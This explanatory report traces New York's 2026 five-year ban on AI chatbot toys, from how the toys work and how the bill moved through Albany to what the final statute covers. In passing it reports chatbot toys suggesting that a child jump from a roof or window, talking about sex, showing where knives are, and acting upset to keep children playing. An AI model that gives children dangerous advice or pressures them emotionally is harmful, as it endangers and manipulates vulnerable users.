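# New York's ban on AI chatbot toys: how it passed and why Governor Hochul signed it

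## What is an AI chatbot toy, and how does a bill become law in New York?

On November 24, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law banning the manufacture, distribution and sale of AI chatbot toys in the state for five years. She signed it at Grandma's Place, a book and toy store in Harlem. The ban covers toys such as talking stuffed animals, dolls and robots, according to *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (King, 2026). *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the ban applies to products for children 12 and under, carries civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and takes effect 90 days after the signing.

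### How a chatbot toy works

A chatbot toy looks like an ordinary plush animal, doll or small robot, but it contains a microphone, a speaker and a WiFi connection. Its replies come from a large language model, which usually runs in a data center rather than in the toy. A large language model is a kind of AI trained on large amounts of text. It composes a reply piece by piece by calculating which words are likely to come next. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, runs on models of this kind.

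When a four-year-old asks a toy rabbit why the moon changes shape, the microphone records the question and the toy sends the recording over the home WiFi to remote servers. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into text. The toy maker's software then sends the text to a language model, normally along with the earlier part of the conversation and standing instructions to play a friendly rabbit, assume the listener is a small child, keep answers short and avoid certain subjects. The model writes a reply, another program converts it into a synthetic voice, and the audio goes back to the toy's speaker. The whole process takes a few seconds. "Guardrails" is the industry's term for the standing instructions and any filter that screens the child's words or the model's reply.

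A doll that plays recorded phrases needs none of this. Its manufacturer chose every phrase in advance, and a parent can hear them all in a couple of minutes. The doll doesn't respond to what the child says or transmit it.

Nobody, including the manufacturer, has a list of everything a chatbot toy might say. *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026) describes one company's plush animals as holding "real-time, unscripted conversations," and another company advertises chats that are "endless." This open-endedness is the selling point, but it also makes the toys hard to check before sale. A tester can only try some conversations and hope they resemble the ones children will have. A short trial may also mislead. *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) reports that the filters in two toys became less reliable the longer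 researchers from the U.S. Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer group, talked to them.

Because the model and its instructions are stored on a server, a company can also change the toy after a family has bought it. The company can fix a bad guardrail overnight without a recall, but a toy that passed a test in October may run on a different model by December without any indication on the box.

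This design also raises privacy concerns, because a toy that sends speech to a server has to collect it first. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, found that all AI toys collect data on children and that some are always listening. Giella reports that PIRG found the microphone in Grok, a plush rocket from the company Curio, picks up everything said nearby whenever the toy is switched on. Some toys also have a camera. The Miko 3, a small robot with a screen for a face, uses AI to recognize faces as well as voices.

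### Who makes the toys, and who supplies the models

Most of the companies named in the New York debate are specialists that few parents would have known five years ago. Miko makes the robot just mentioned. Giella gives its price as $300, but Andrew Gounardes, the ban's Senate sponsor, said in a June press release that a Miko robot cost under $150 in big-box stores. Curio sells Grok and a banana slug named Professor Linus. FoloToy, a Singapore company, makes the Kumma teddy bear and the Momo panda, which cost about $100, contain a removable AI box and are recommended for children as young as three. Other toys include a $199 yeti from ebloma, a "smart bunny" from Alilo and a $120 panda from GoLabs. NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* mentions that some toys are marketed for two-year-olds.

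The biggest toy brands disagree about using AI. New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) notes with some alarm that Mattel, which makes Barbie and Fisher-Price toys, announced a partnership with OpenAI to bring AI to its products. Sherrie Rollins Westin, chief executive of Sesame Workshop, the nonprofit behind *Sesame Street*, ruled out an AI-powered Elmo, saying it could compete with the bond between a child and an adult.

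In March 2026, AI chatbot toys were booming in China and becoming more popular in the United States, according to Route Fifty's *New York lawmaker wants moratorium on sale of AI chatbot-enabled kids' toys* (2026). But on December 3, nine days after Hochul signed the ban, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported that Amazon was removing many of these toys and putting strict controls on future ones.

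Few toy makers could build a large language model of their own, so they rent one. When Route Fifty looked into the matter, the major AI companies had not released toys themselves, but other companies were using their models in toys. This seems odd, since OpenAI states publicly that its products are not for children under 13.

AI companies sell to two groups of customers, users and developers, under separate terms. Someone who opens ChatGPT on a phone is a user, and the age limit applies to users. A developer is a business that pays for a direct connection to the model, called an API, through which its own software sends text and receives replies. When FoloToy puts a chatbot in a bear, FoloToy holds the account, accepts the developer terms and pays the AI company. The child never sees a sign-up page, so nobody asks the child's age.

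Developer terms vary by company. Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, a secondhand account of PIRG's research, reports that Google bars developers from using its Gemini models in products for anyone under 18. OpenAI's looser terms forbid products that "exploit, endanger, or sexualize" minors but otherwise leave toy makers considerable freedom. A talking bear that would break Google's rules may therefore comply with OpenAI's.

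Neither set of rules has much effect if the supplier does not check who is signing up. PIRG tested this by registering with AI companies as "PIRG AI Toy Inc." Most asked for an email address, a credit card and a ticked box. Only Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked whether minors would use the product. Within minutes the researchers had the access they needed to build an AI toy. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports PIRG's conclusion that leading AI companies do little to police what paying developers do with their models.

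An AI company can cut off a toy maker that uses its models, and OpenAI has done so at least once. *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (Veltman, 2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy in November 2025, after PIRG published what the Kumma bear would talk about. The bear was off the market for a while, then returned. PIRG found that FoloToy had fixed the weak guardrails, but that it had become harder to tell which company's model the bear was using.

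Under this arrangement, the company that knows the model best designed it for adults, and a toy company has to make it suitable for a three-year-old. R.J. Cross, a PIRG director, told Giella that toy makers "are not always capable" of this. New York's legislators banned the toy, whichever model it runs on, rather than regulating the suppliers' terms.

### How a bill becomes law in Albany

New York's legislature has two chambers, the Senate and the Assembly, and both must pass a bill in the same words before it can go to the governor. Sponsors therefore often have a colleague in the other chamber introduce a matching bill, with its own number, so that the two can move at the same time. The chatbot toy ban was S.9408 in the Senate, where Gounardes introduced it on March 10, 2026, and A.11144 in the Assembly, where Rebecca Kassay and three colleagues introduced it on April 24.

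The leader of each chamber first sends a new bill to a committee, according to City & State's *How does New York's Legislature work?* (2020). The two chambers can choose different committees for the same proposal. The Senate sent its first version of the ban, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), to the Committee on Consumer Protection, while the Assembly sent its bill to Science and Technology. A committee may hold hearings and amend the text, then votes to kill the bill or send it on toward a vote of the full chamber.

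Every amendment produces a new print, meaning a fresh official copy of the whole bill, with a letter after the number. The original has no letter, the first amended print is A, the next is B. The heading of the final Assembly text, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), records the process in dense official prose: twice the bill was "ordered reprinted as amended" and went back to the committee. Hence 11144-B. The Senate's bill reached its final form after a single amendment and so became 9408-A. The letters count the revisions within one chamber, and it means nothing that they differ. (Small print at the foot of the page is a better guide to kinship. The first Senate print and the last Assembly print both bear the drafting number 14962, with different version numbers after it.)

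If the two chambers want different versions of a bill, they have to reconcile the texts. They can do this formally through a conference committee, to which each chamber's leader appoints five members, according to a New York State Senate guide. Sponsors can also keep amending the two bills until they match.

Even then there are two bills, and the governor can sign only one. Substitution solves this. Once one chamber has passed its bill, the other can replace its own matching bill on the calendar with that one and vote on it under the first chamber's number. A reader who looks up the replaced bill may find that it never got a final vote and conclude that the proposal died, when it actually passed under the other number.

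After a bill that began in the Senate passes the legislature, the Secretary of the Senate, an employee of the chamber, must deliver it to the governor. The Senate's rules allow "thirty calendar legislative days" after passage for this. If a legislative day is a day on which the chamber sits, as in many American legislatures, thirty of them can span most of a year. Bills that pass in the rush of early June routinely reach the governor in the autumn or in December.

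The delay matters because the governor's time to act starts only when the bill is delivered. Article IV, section 7 of the state constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. A vetoed bill goes back to the chamber where it started, with the governor's objections, and can still become law if two-thirds of each chamber votes for it again. If the governor does nothing for ten days, the bill becomes law without a signature, which the New York State Assembly calls "pocket approval."

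The constitution has a different rule for the end of a session. After the legislature's final adjournment, a bill becomes law only if the governor approves it within thirty days. If the governor does not act, the bill fails, which is called a pocket veto. But Reinvent Albany, a group that monitors state government, points out in *The Bill Passed* that the legislature has not formally adjourned since the 1970s. In practice, the group says, the governor has ten days to act on bills that arrive by December 21 and thirty days for those that arrive in the last days of the year. It suspects that every pocket veto since the last formal adjournment has been unconstitutional.

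Reference works disagree on whether the thirty days include Sundays. Reinvent Albany excludes them, while the New York City Bar Association's glossary, *New York State Legislative Process*, includes them. The constitution excludes Sundays only in its sentence about the ten days, which supports the Bar Association's count.

None of that affected the chatbot toy ban, because Hochul signed it in November, when the ten-day rule applied. She could have stopped the ban only with a veto, since the bill would have become law if she had ignored it. She signed it on Tuesday, November 24, so it should have reached her no earlier than Thursday, November 12, not counting the two Sundays in between. The Senate had passed it more than five months earlier, on June 2.

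## Who sponsored the ban, and how did it pass the legislature?

Andrew Gounardes, a Democratic state senator from southern Brooklyn, announced at a panel on artificial intelligence on March 8, 2026, that he was drafting the ban, a moratorium on chatbot toys. He said he had three little kids and there was "no way in hell" he thought a teddy bear or a Barbie should have a chatbot in it.

Gounardes's office was still working out the details that day and had no draft to share, according to City & State's *Gounardes wants moratorium on sale of AI chatbot-enabled kids' toys* (2026). He didn't know who would sponsor a matching bill in the Assembly. Hochul's office said only that she would review any bill that passed both chambers. Tech:NYC, an industry group, responded that the state should pass a general data privacy law first. Two days later, on March 10, Gounardes introduced S.9408.

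Gounardes had already sponsored the RAISE Act with Assemblymember Alex Bores, who joined him on the panel. Hochul signed a weakened version in December 2025. The act requires developers of the most advanced AI systems to write safety plans and to alert regulators to threatening incidents within 72 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). Unlike the toy bill, it does not take products off the market. Gounardes does not oppose AI in general. He and Bores both told the panel that they use it in their daily lives, and both were concerned with teaching children about it.

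### The case for a pause

Gounardes made his fullest argument in a press release that the New York State Senate published on June 2, the day it passed his bill. "AI-powered toys are a Twilight Zone episode come to life," he said. He had also made the comparison in March, but this time he named Talky Tina, a living doll from a 1963 episode, who he said takes advantage of a lonely child. (In the episode, the doll threatens the girl's stepfather.) Gounardes said that Rod Serling, who created the television series, had warned that this moment would come, but that New York still had time to act.

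Gounardes's argument for a moratorium is mostly about timing, because companies are already selling these toys to small children and nobody has shown that they are safe. He wanted the state to stop sales for five years so that experts could study the effects and design protections. The legislature could then extend the ban or let the toys back in, perhaps under new rules. Someone who doesn't believe that chatbot toys harm children can still accept this reasoning if they think that serious harm is plausible and that children lose little by waiting. Gounardes went further and said the pause should come "before more damage is done," which assumes that some damage has already occurred.

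Most of the release describes the possible damage, beginning with emotional attachment. A chatbot toy is always available and fits its replies to the child, and Gounardes argued that companies design it this way to create a bond. He considered children under five at particular risk because, according to the release, they cannot yet tell an AI from a human. He also argued that a child who spends too much time with such a toy, especially in place of people, misses chances to learn empathy and how to adapt to others. He thought the danger was greatest for children who are socially isolated or have depression, anxiety or autism.

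He offered little evidence for this. He cited "one study" on attachment without naming it, and gave unsourced survey figures showing that nearly two-thirds of parents worry AI toys will reduce time with friends and family, and 63% expect them to reduce other kinds of play. Those figures measure parents' fears, which could overstate or understate the toys' actual effect.

His example of physical danger is more specific. A tester told a Miko robot about liking to jump from high things, mentioned jumping from a bunk bed, and asked where else would be good. Miko suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe. Gounardes blamed the technology in general, arguing that the models learn from huge amounts of adult material on the internet and lack the context to recognize when a child is talking about doing something dangerous. One exchange doesn't show how often a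 toy gives advice like this, but this toy was already in ordinary stores, and a small child could easily ask the same question.

On privacy, Gounardes argued that chatbot toys record family conversations in the background and that at least some models share data with outside companies for analytics and advertising. In February 2026, two US senators had already found an open website from which anyone could download thousands of records of Miko's exchanges with individual children.

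Gounardes also objected to how companies make money from the toys after the sale, through subscriptions, virtual currencies and paywalled content. Parents know these from phone games, but he found them worse in a toy that a child has come to depend on, because the child may struggle to stop when the free time runs out.

He was less precise about who was responsible. "Big Tech companies put profits before kids' safety, and families pay the price," he said, noting that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, had opened an inquiry into seven major chatbot developers. But the ban mainly stops sales by the small specialist firms that make the toys. It affects the large AI companies indirectly, because they lose some customers.

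A bigger problem with his case is that the background section of his June 2 release described an outdated version of the bill. It said the moratorium would run while four state offices studied the toys' risks. The first version, New York State Senate's *S. 9408* (2026), did order that study, with a report due within four years. But an amendment removed the study, and the version the Senate passed that day, New York State Senate's *S. 9408--A* (2026), does not include it.

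Gounardes kept making the argument after the study was dropped. In November, *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026), a staff report by the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, paraphrased him as saying that the pause gives the state time to study how the toys affect children and to develop safeguards. The ban provides that time but does not require anyone to do the research, so lawmakers will depend on universities, advocacy groups or agencies that choose to do it.

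Rebecca Kassay, a Democrat from Port Jefferson, on Long Island, sponsored the bill in the Assembly. Hughes quotes her as saying that consumer protections, especially those for young people, "must keep up with rapidly evolving technologies." Kassay treats chatbot toys as an ordinary consumer safety problem, in which a product reached stores before there were rules for it. That is a reason to regulate the toys, but it doesn't explain why the state should ban them rather than set a safety standard. The case for a ban depends on Gounardes's argument that nobody yet knows enough to write a good standard.

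Three other Assembly Democrats co-sponsored the bill: Phil Steck from the Albany area, Deborah Glick of Manhattan and Andrew Hevesi of Queens. Neither Gounardes's release nor Hughes's and Fingerlakes1.com's news reports on the signing quote them, so their reasons for supporting the bill are unclear from these sources.

### From introduction to the floor

The Assembly dates below come mainly from FastDemocracy's *Relates to a prohibition on chatbot toys* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site.

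| Date in 2026 | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Senate | Gounardes introduces S.9408, which goes to the Committee on Consumer Protection |
| April 24 | Assembly | Kassay introduces A.11144, which goes to the Committee on Science and Technology |
| May 8 | Assembly | First amendment (11144-A); the bill returns to Science and Technology |
| May 13 | Assembly | Science and Technology sends the bill to the Codes Committee |
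| May 14 | Assembly | Second amendment (11144-B); the bill returns to Codes |
| May 20 | Assembly | Codes sends the bill to the Rules Committee |
| May 28 | Assembly | Rules sends the bill to third reading |
| June 2 | Senate | The Senate passes S.9408-A |
| June 2 | Assembly | S.9408-A takes the place of A.11144-B |
| June 2 to 4 | Assembly | The Assembly passes S.9408-A |
| November 24 | Governor | Hochul signs the bill |

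Gounardes's Senate bill had no Assembly counterpart for more than six weeks. When Kassay introduced one on April 24, she used his text, including the drafting number at the foot of the page. She was its only sponsor at first, but Steck, Glick and Hevesi had joined by the first amendment on May 8. New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026) reproduces the original print and the two amended ones. The headings of the amended prints list all four sponsors under the April 24 date, but the original names only Kassay.

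The Assembly seems to have settled the bill's final wording. Each new draft received a higher version number. The two original prints are numbered 03, the Assembly's first and second amendments are 04 and 06, and the Senate's only amendment is 07. The amended Senate print still has its original date, March 10, but the numbering suggests that Gounardes changed his bill last, to match the Assembly's text as of May 14. The amendments dropped the interagency study and gave companies more time before the ban starts.

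The Codes Committee reviews bills that create penalties, so a bill with fines of up to $15,000 a day would normally go through it. The printed heading of 11144-B lists only Science and Technology, although Codes also had the bill. The Rules Committee controls which bills reach the Assembly floor in the last weeks of the session. Third reading is the final stage before a vote by the whole chamber, but the leadership still decides when, or whether, to call a bill on that calendar.

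Kassay's bill reached third reading on May 28, days before the end of the session. The Assembly voted on it less than six weeks after it was introduced there.

Legislators passed several other AI bills at the same time. City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* lists a bill against harmful chatbot features for minors, one requiring disclosure of the data used to train AI models, and one requiring news organizations to disclose their use of AI. Gounardes and Bores also sponsored the training data bill.

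Lawmakers outside New York were also considering a toy moratorium. In late May the California Senate unanimously passed a four-year moratorium on toys for anyone under 18, according to The Genius of Play's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026), a toy-industry notice from the day before New York's Senate voted. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports that a member of Congress had introduced a federal bill and that a Maryland proposal to regulate the toys had died. It also says New York's lawmakers acted on concerns about young children's privacy and emotional health, which were also the main themes of Gounardes's release.

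### The votes

The New York State Senate routinely substitutes Assembly bills for identical Senate bills. Soon after the Senate convened on June 2, the clerk read 35 substitutions in a row, according to the session transcript, *The Stenographic Record* (2026). In each, a senator moved to take the Assembly bill out of committee and put it in place of the Senate bill.

The Senate passed the toy ban as S.9408-A, and the Assembly substituted it for Kassay's bill, A.11144, the same day. FastDemocracy's history of A.11144 ends with that substitution. By June 4, the New York State Senate page for Kassay's bill listed it as having passed the Assembly through S.9408. The Assembly must therefore have voted on June 2, 3 or 4, but neither page gives the exact day.

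The vote counts are also missing. FastDemocracy has no voting records for A.11144. Gounardes's announcement of the Senate's passage and City & State's report that the bill passed both chambers give no counts, and neither account mentions a floor debate. These sources therefore don't show whether the vote was unanimous or contested. The Senate's June 2 transcript could be checked for a roll call and any speeches in that chamber.

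Votes on two other bills from that period are easy to confuse with the votes on this one. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports a unanimous Assembly vote on June 5, but that vote was on A.10379, the separate bill on chatbots that interact with minors. O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026) gives votes of 102 to 39 in the Assembly and 44 to 16 in the Senate for a "moratorium," which applies to data centers.

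### Why the signature took until November

Hochul signed the toy ban 175 days after the Senate passed it. The bill spent most of that time in the legislature, since under the ten-day rule she should have had it for at most twelve days, counting Sundays.

Hughes and *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* report the signing, but neither gives the actual delivery date or the chapter number, which New York assigns to each law enacted in a given year.

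The wait was normal for Albany. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) explains that a governor can ask the legislature to hold a bill until later in the year, and Hochul had until the end of 2026 to act on the AI bills that passed in June. A column in the New York Law Journal (2025) describes the rush of signings and vetoes in late December as a New York holiday tradition.

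Other AI bills also waited for Hochul's signature. She signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. The bill on chatbots and minors, which completed its passage through the legislature on June 5, 2026, became law on October 28, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). That 145-day wait was a month shorter than the toy ban's.

A governor's staff can use these months to negotiate. Hochul and legislators agreed on revisions to the RAISE Act the same day she signed it, Bloomberg Government reported. New York usually handles such deals through a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that changes a law the governor has agreed to sign. For the toy ban, neither Hughes nor the Fingerlakes1.com report mentions negotiations, a promised amendment, or a request from Hochul that the legislature hold the bill, though such a request would be the usual explanation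 for such a late delivery.

The delay also ran past the November 3 election, in which Hochul was seeking another term. Bloomberg Government described reining in Big Tech as a key part of her campaign, and MultiState suggested during the summer that she might sign popular bills before the vote and controversial ones afterward. That forecast covered a whole group of bills, and it fits the toy ban poorly. The toy ban and the law on chatbots and minors both restrict AI products to protect children, yet Hochul signed the chatbot law six days before the election and the toy ban three weeks after it. No source gives her explanation for the timing.

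## How did the text change, and what does the final law prohibit?

The bill Hochul signed is less than half as long as the one Gounardes introduced in March. The wording of the ban itself, section 1801, did not change, but legislators cut or rewrote most of the rest. The March print, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026), has five sections, while the final text, which the Senate published under the same title, has three.

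| Provision | March print | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on making and selling chatbot toys | Section 1801 | Unchanged |
| Interagency study | Due within four years of the effective date | Removed |
| Definition of "child" | A person under 13 | Removed |
| Definitions of "AI model training" and "data analytics" | Included | Removed |
| Whom the attorney general can sue | Any person or business that has violated the law | An operator that has violated the law or is about to |
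| Maximum penalty | $15,000 a day for each violation | Unchanged |
| Proof that someone was injured | Not needed | Unchanged |
| Severability clause | Included | Removed |
| Start of the ban | Sixtieth day after the bill becomes law | Ninetieth day |
| End of the ban | Five years after it starts | Unchanged |

Most of these changes came together in the Assembly's first amendment, on May 8. That print, New York State Assembly's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026), already lacks the study, limits lawsuits to operators and starts the ban on the ninetieth day. It still has the severability clause, which disappeared six days later in the New York State Assembly's second amendment. (The only other edit in that round was to write "5 years" instead of "five years.")

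### The missing study

The March version of the bill required four officials to report on chatbot toys: the secretary of state, the commissioner of mental health, the attorney general, and the head of the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust. They had to cover fifteen matters, including anything else they considered relevant.

The officials had to examine whether the toys make children emotionally dependent or replace human company, how the effects vary with a child's stage of development, and how a toy responds when a child's words suggest danger. They also had to find out whether parental controls work and whether parents use them. They had to establish what the toys record, including passively, who receives the data, and how well companies protect it, and to look at the subscriptions and virtual currencies that Gounardes later criticized.

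The first item on the list was the toys' educational value, so the officials had to consider benefits as well as risks. Gounardes's June press release left out the benefits, describing a study of "the potential risks they pose."

The study also provided a reason for the ban to last five years. A report due within four years would have reached the governor, the legislative leaders and four committee chairs at least a year before the ban expired, and the public could have read it online. The final law doesn't require any office to report findings to legislators before the ban ends.

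The study might have produced little useful evidence. The March version of the bill gave the officials no budget and no new power to demand records from toy companies. Because New York shops could not have sold the toys, the officials would also have struggled to observe how families in the state use them, and would have had to rely on toys already in homes or on evidence from other states. Still, four named offices would have had a deadline for answering the question that Gounardes gave as the reason for the pause.

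Like Gounardes, MultiState, which tracks state legislation, described the study in June as if it were still in the bill. It told readers that the moratorium on the toys would run "while a task force studies their developmental impact." The official one-sentence summary on the New York State Senate's page for Kassay's bill is more accurate because it covers only the ban.

It is unclear why legislators dropped the study, since neither the amended prints nor Gounardes's release gives a reason. They may have thought that cutting it would make Hochul more likely to sign the toy ban. In a June 2 Assembly debate on an unrelated bill that ordered a study of court rulings, a member listed as Ms. Walsh doubted that the bill would become law because the governor "really doesn't like studies," according to the transcript from the New York State Assembly (2026). Her remark is weak evidence, because she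 opposed that bill and wasn't talking about toys.

Neither Hughes's report on the signing nor *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* mentions a later agreement to restore the study. The legislature could still order one in a separate bill during the five years.

### The smaller cuts

The definitions of "child," "AI model training" and "data analytics" were removed along with the study, the only part of the bill that needed them. Removing the definition of "child" does not change which toys the ban covers, because the law takes its age limit from a federal definition of a toy.

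A severability clause states that if a court strikes down one part of a law, the legislature wants the rest to survive. Courts can separate an invalid provision from a valid one without such a clause, but they then have to decide what the legislature would have wanted. The clause was more useful in March, when the study could have gone ahead even if a court had blocked the ban. Almost everything in the final law depends on section 1801, so little would survive if a court struck that section down.

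### What is an "AI companion"?

The law defines a chatbot toy as an AI companion "embedded in or integrated with a children's toy." Its drafters took the definition of "children's toy" from federal law and the definition of "AI companion" from section 1700 of New York's General Business Law, which the state wrote for a different product.

Section 1700 belongs to Article 47, which sets rules for chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025) reports that the rules took effect on November 5, 2025. Companies must direct users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Companies whose toys meet the definition should already have been following these rules for a year before Hochul signed the ban.

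Under New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system that uses AI and is "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user." The relationship can be "intimate, romantic or platonic," or simply companionship. The system must simulate it by:

- "retaining information on prior interactions or user sessions and user preferences," so as to personalize the exchange and keep the user engaged;
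- "asking unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to the user; and
- "sustaining an ongoing dialogue concerning matters personal to the user."

In ordinary legal drafting, the "and" before the last item means that a system needs all three features. GeekRadar's *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026), a guide from a small technology site, reads the list the same way and notes that a microphone, an internet connection or an "AI" badge on the box doesn't settle whether a toy is covered.

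Section 1700 also excludes three kinds of system from the definition of an AI companion. The first is a chatbot that a business uses "solely for customer service" or strictly to give information about its products. The second is one that a business uses "solely for internal purposes or employee productivity." The third is a system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance. A company selling a homework robot might try to use the third exclusion, but that would be hard to justify for a plush animal that chats about a child's day. The section does not exclude educational toys as such.

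This definition differs from politicians' descriptions of the ban. Gounardes's New York State Senate release described chatbot toys as stuffed animals, robots, dolls and voice-activated devices with large language models that connect to the internet and respond to children. Hochul's office also referred to toys that hold conversations over an internet connection. The statute requires neither a large language model nor an internet connection, so a toy that runs its AI on an internal chip could still count. But a toy that chats counts only if it also has the three relationship features. A parent who relied on the press releases would probably expect the ban to remove more toys than it does.

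### What is a "children's toy"?

The federal definition comes from a law restricting phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. Under the U.S. Code, a children's toy is a consumer product "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for a child 12 or younger to use in play.

A company can't avoid the ban just by printing "13+" on a teddy bear. Regulators and courts must consider the manufacturer's statement about the product's intended use, including any age label, but a label counts only if it is reasonable. They must also consider how the company packages, displays and advertises the product, whether consumers commonly see it as meant for children of the ages the law covers, and the age guidelines that federal product safety staff issued in 2002, or any later version.

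A phone or an ordinary smart speaker falls outside this definition, even if a six-year-old talks to it every day, because its maker didn't design it for children to play with. A teenager's robot might also fall outside it.

The words "integrated with" also prevent a company from avoiding the ban by putting the AI in a phone app that speaks through a doll, or in a removable box like the one in FoloToy's animals. GeekRadar reads the law as covering a companion connected to the toy as well as one built into it, so the location of the processor shouldn't matter. It is less clear whether the law covers a box sold separately for use with any stuffed animal.

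### What the ban forbids and what a violation costs

Section 1801 forbids any person or business to "manufacture, exchange, hold for sale, distribute, or sell" a chatbot toy in New York. It also applies to their agents, employees, affiliates and owners. "Hold for sale" covers stock on a shelf or in a warehouse, and the law has no exception for toys a shop bought before the ban began. A factory in New York could not make the toys even if it shipped them all abroad.

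Owning a chatbot toy and letting a child play with one remain legal. The law doesn't prohibit running the servers for toys that families already have, so companies can apparently keep those toys working throughout the five-year ban. The ban does apply to reselling a toy, because it covers any "person" who sells one and makes no exception for yard sales, although the state seems unlikely to pursue a parent over such a sale.

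The attorney general enforces the ban in court and can ask a judge to order a company to stop violating it. The attorney general can also seek civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, and preliminary relief, an order that stops sales during the case.

The attorney general has to show only that the product is a chatbot toy and that the defendant did one of the forbidden things with it. The state does not have to prove that the toy injured anyone, and a company can't defend itself by showing that its toy is harmless. This makes the state's job much easier because, according to Gounardes, nobody yet understood the long-term effects on children.

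The legislature didn't explain how to count violations. If offering one model for sale is one violation per day, a company that did so for 30 days would face a maximum penalty of $450,000. If each toy is a separate violation, the maximum could be many times higher. Even the lower daily maximum, $15,000, equals the price of 150 of FoloToy's $100 bears. But the law sets no minimum, so a judge could impose far less.

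The law creates no criminal offense and gives parents no right to sue. Before the ban starts, the state may adopt any rules needed to carry it out, but the law doesn't say which agency should write them. Unless an agency writes rules, the courts will probably have to decide the harder questions about the definition.

### How the law would apply to four cases

The ban has not started yet, so no court has applied it. The answers below are interpretations of the law's text, and a judge could disagree with them.

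#### A bear that remembers the child

GeekRadar gives the example of a toy bear that stores the name of a child's favorite dinosaur and, a day later, brings up something the child was worried about. If the bear asks about the worry and then carries on a conversation about the child's life, it has all three features of an AI companion. Nobody could legally sell it in New York once the ban begins.

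Memory alone would not bring the bear under the ban. If the company reprogrammed the bear to ask about feelings only when the child mentioned them first, it would still store the child's secrets and talk about them. But it would no longer ask unprompted emotional questions, so on the natural reading of "and" the ban would not cover it. A company could make this change with a software update and reverse it after selling the toy, although the state might then argue that the company had designed the bear as a companion all along.

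The word "questions" may also be too narrow. According to Hughes, PIRG found toys that acted upset when a child had to leave. A toy can pressure a child by asking an emotional question, such as "Don't you like me anymore?", but it can apply similar pressure by sighing and saying it will be lonely, which isn't a question.

#### A doll with recorded phrases

A doll that plays recorded phrases is legal. It might play "How are you feeling today?" when a child presses its hand, but it doesn't use AI, keeps no information about the child and can't continue the conversation.

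A doll that recognizes speech and picks a suitable recording is a little closer to being covered by the ban. Section 1700 defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, and this doll's software might qualify. But without memory and an ongoing personal conversation, the doll still wouldn't be an AI companion.

#### A talking toy that keeps no memory

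This case is harder because "no memory" can mean two things. One is that the toy retains nothing from one question to the next. The ban almost certainly doesn't cover such a toy.

More often, the toy's software reuses the earlier part of the conversation for each reply. If the company deletes everything when the child switches the toy off, the toy has a memory only during the conversation. Section 1700 refers to "prior interactions or user sessions," and the "or" suggests that earlier remarks in the same session could count. But the system must also simulate a "sustained" relationship, which is difficult for a toy that keeps nothing between sessions. The second argument seems stronger, so the law probably doesn't cover this toy either, but a court could go either way.

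If the ban doesn't cover toys without a long memory, it has a significant gap. Those toys can still tell a child where to find matches or talk about sex, which are among the conversations Hochul's office cited when she signed the law.

The separate law on chatbots and minors partly fills this gap. Brinsa reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026) that it became Chapter 368 when Hochul signed it in October. The law (New York State Senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, 2026) applies to any generative AI system that uses ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses," whether or not it remembers anything. From January 1, 2027, companies may not give minors a chatbot that produces sexually explicit material, flatters them, or suggests that it is alive or has human emotions. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation.

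A toy rabbit without memory might therefore stay on sale in New York but be unable to tell a child that it is a real rabbit or that it feels sad. That would be a strange product, and some companies may decide it isn't worth making. The October law's list of unsafe features doesn't include advice about matches or knives, however, so that risk would remain. (Both laws add an "Article 48" to the General Business Law, with overlapping section numbers, which is likely to confuse people until someone renumbers one of them.)

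#### A shop that sells another company's toy

A shop violates section 1801 if it keeps a chatbot toy on its shelves after the ban begins. Hughes reports that the law applies to both online and physical retailers, and the text supports that. But it is doubtful that the attorney general can use the toy law to sue the shop.

In the March print, the attorney general could sue any person or business that had violated the law. The May 8 amendment also allowed lawsuits against someone "about to" break the law, but it limited all these lawsuits to an "operator," meaning someone who "operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy." A company such as FoloToy, which sells a bear and arranges the AI service behind it, clearly fits this definition, whereas a neighborhood shop that buys the bear from a distributor doesn't operate the AI service.

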